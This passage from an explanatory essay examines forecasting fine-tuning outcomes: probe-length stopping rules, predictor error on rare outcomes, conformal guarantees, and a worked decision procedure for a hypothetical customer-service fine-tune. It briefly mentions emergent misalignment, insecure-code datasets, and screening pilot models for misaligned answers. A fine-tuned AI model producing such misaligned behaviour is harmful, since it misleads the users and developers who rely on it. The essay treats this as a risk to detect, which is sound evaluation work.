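Their stopping rule is to continue probing until the next step costs more than the reduction in error is worth. If each step costs λ and the developer counts one unit of cost as equal to γ units of squared error, the best length is

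c* = (αK/γλ)^(1/(α+1))

With γλ = 0.01, the formula gives 100 steps for the first column of the invented example and about 159 for the second. The formula does not include F, so a task with a very high floor can get the same probe length as one with a low floor. A developer therefore has to check the floor separately to decide whether a forecast is worth making.

Luo, Wang and Tang estimated these quantities by repeating each task 1,500 times at every probe length, using models with up to 8 billion weights. The regime assigned by the probe matched the full analysis for 69% of tasks at 25 steps and 90% at 100 steps. Probes of 200 steps did no better and took 71% more compute. Similarly, doubling TuneAhead's probe from 100 to 200 steps raises the share of forecasts within two points only from 82.5% to 82.8%.

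Luo, Wang and Tang prove only that V(c) can't shrink faster than some power law late in training, and only where training behaves regularly. They do not claim that all fine-tuning follows such a law, and they expect a task's regime to change with the model or the training settings. The stopping rule, however, treats the proven lower bound as if it were the actual curve. The experiments also support the theory less strongly than they may appear to, because the researchers adjusted the measurements before fitting the curves so that uncertainty never rose with probe length. They also assigned tasks to regimes using the same fitted values that separate the regimes in their diagram.

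The decomposition also describes an ideal predictor. A real one has a third source of error, the gap between its forecast and the best forecast possible from the same information. This gap includes extrapolation error, which a longer probe will not fix if the predictor was fitted to runs unlike the one it is predicting. The work also does not cover side effects such as emergent misalignment.

### Rare outcomes

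A predictor can have a low average error and still perform poorly on the cases that matter. Luo and colleagues show how TuneAhead could screen planned runs by approving only those whose predicted exam score is above a chosen threshold. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Score needed | Runs that truly reach it, % | Runs approved, % | Successes that get approved, % | Approved runs that succeed, % |
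|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0 | 43.4 | 96.0 | 97 |
| 55% | 38.2 | 36.1 | 94.5 | 100 |
| 60% | 30.3 | 27.6 | 91.3 | 100 |
| 65% | 19.1 | 17.7 | 88.0 | 95 |
| 70% | 2.9 | 8.8 | 84.0 | 28 |

At a threshold of 50%, successful approved runs make up 0.960 × 44.0% = 42.2% of all runs. Since 43.4% of all runs were approved, about 97% of approved runs succeeded. At 70%, the same calculation gives 0.840 × 2.9/8.8 = 28%. In a test set of 370 runs, that is about 11 successes, 9 of them among the 33 approved runs. With so few runs, the true success rate among approved runs could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 44%.

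Every row uses the same forecasts, so their typical error is the same. But about 60 runs scored between 65% and 70%, more than five times as many as scored above 70%, so forecasts that were only slightly too high could lead TuneAhead to approve many failing runs. The share of failing runs it approved rose from 2% at the lowest threshold to 6.6% at the highest. Even if that share had stayed at 2%, only about 55% of the runs approved at the highest threshold would have succeeded, because so few runs scored that high.

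Severe side effects may be rare too. If a predictor flagged them at the same rates as in the last row, only 28% of the datasets it flagged would be harmful, but the share of harmful datasets would fall from 2.9% overall to about 0.5% among those it cleared. A developer could use such a predictor to decide which datasets to test first, but not to reject datasets without a test.

Conformal prediction has the same problem with rare outcomes. In an example by Cortés-Ciriano and Bender, a model classified compounds by whether they strongly block hERG, a channel in heart cells. It marked 1,242 test predictions as reliable, and 98% of these were correct. But only 28 of the 1,242 compounds were strong blockers, and the model classified only 4 of those correctly. Calibrating strong blockers separately from other compounds addresses this problem. For fine-tuning, a 90% guarantee for harmful runs would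 then require at least nine past runs that caused the harm.

Another version directly limits the share of failures among approved cases. Srivastava and Kassetty set that limit at 20% when selecting compounds. With calibration compounds from familiar families, 30% of the selected compounds were failures on average. With compounds from new families, the share was 17%, but the method selected only about 16 of 832 compounds on average, and none in a third of the repetitions.

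### A procedure for one planned run

These parts can be combined into a decision procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Compare the run's data, base model, training procedure and behaviour of interest with those of past runs. Treat any feature that never varied in the past runs as untested if it changes now.
2. Look for known cliffs, meaning past pairs of runs in which a similar small change altered the outcome.
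3. Compute an interval from calibration runs that resemble the planned one, and compare it with the limit that matters for the decision.
4. Accept the forecast if the run passes the first two checks and the whole interval lies on the safe side of the limit. Run a pilot if the doubt concerns something that a cheaper run can reproduce. Otherwise, decline to forecast.

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 40,000 of its customer-service dialogues, using LoRA and AdamW with a batch size of 16. The company needs the model to still score at least 65% on MMLU afterward, and TuneAhead predicts 68%.

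The base model, optimizer and batch size match the past runs, but the run is outside the domain in two ways. The dataset is larger than the tested maximum of 25,000 examples, and it comes from private dialogues instead of public instruction data.

A small change to the dataset may also have a large effect on what the model learns. An earlier version caused no side effects, but it included notes explaining why agents refused some refunds, and the new version leaves them out. The two insecure-code datasets differed in a similar way, so the company needs a separate test for side effects.

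With q = 2.4 points, the interval runs from 65.6% to 70.4%, entirely above the limit. But the 90% guarantee doesn't apply, because no calibration run used data like this.

The company therefore fine-tunes on 4,000 of the dialogues with three seeds, which takes about 30% of the compute of the full run. TuneAhead forecasts a score of 67.9% for this pilot, but the three models average 64.2%. Only 9 of the 99 calibration runs had errors above 2.4 points, so the pilot's error of 3.7 points suggests that TuneAhead is less accurate on these dialogues. The company also asks the three models 300 questions in total, some ordinary and some about refunds, and finds no misaligned answers. If the three models behave alike, their true rate of misaligned answers to such questions is probably below 1%.

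The company should withhold the 68% forecast. The pilot provides no good reason to expect a score above 65%, and it did not test the effect of the larger dataset. If the company still wants the full run, it should treat that run as an experiment and measure the result before deciding on a release.

### The cost of declining

A strict domain excludes novel runs, which are often the ones a developer most wants forecast. For example, it would exclude every run on a newly released base model, with which the developer has the least experience. Withholding predictions can also discard good candidates. When Srivastava and Kassetty chose the 124 compounds with the highest predicted values, 61.5% were hits. When they first excluded the most uncertain fifth of the compounds, the hit rate fell to 59.1%.

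A developer who withholds a prediction may still be able to make one later, because a pilot run can enlarge the predictor's domain. Morger and colleagues point to studies in which a few well-chosen new measurements greatly extended a model's domain. For a new base model, a developer could keep the old predictor and collect 19 calibration runs, using the 18th smallest error as q. With three repetitions of each, this takes about 170 GPU-hours, a twentieth of the compute needed to refit TuneAhead to 400 new runs. The interval may be too wide to be useful, but it would apply to further runs of the same kind on that model.

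But a single successful pilot is weak evidence. If errors on the new kind of run were twice as large as before, the pilot's error would still fall within q 59% of the time. A pilot also tests only what it reproduces, so one on a small model or with little training can miss effects that need a large model or a long run. When a developer can't afford a pilot that includes the doubtful feature, the full run has to be the test.
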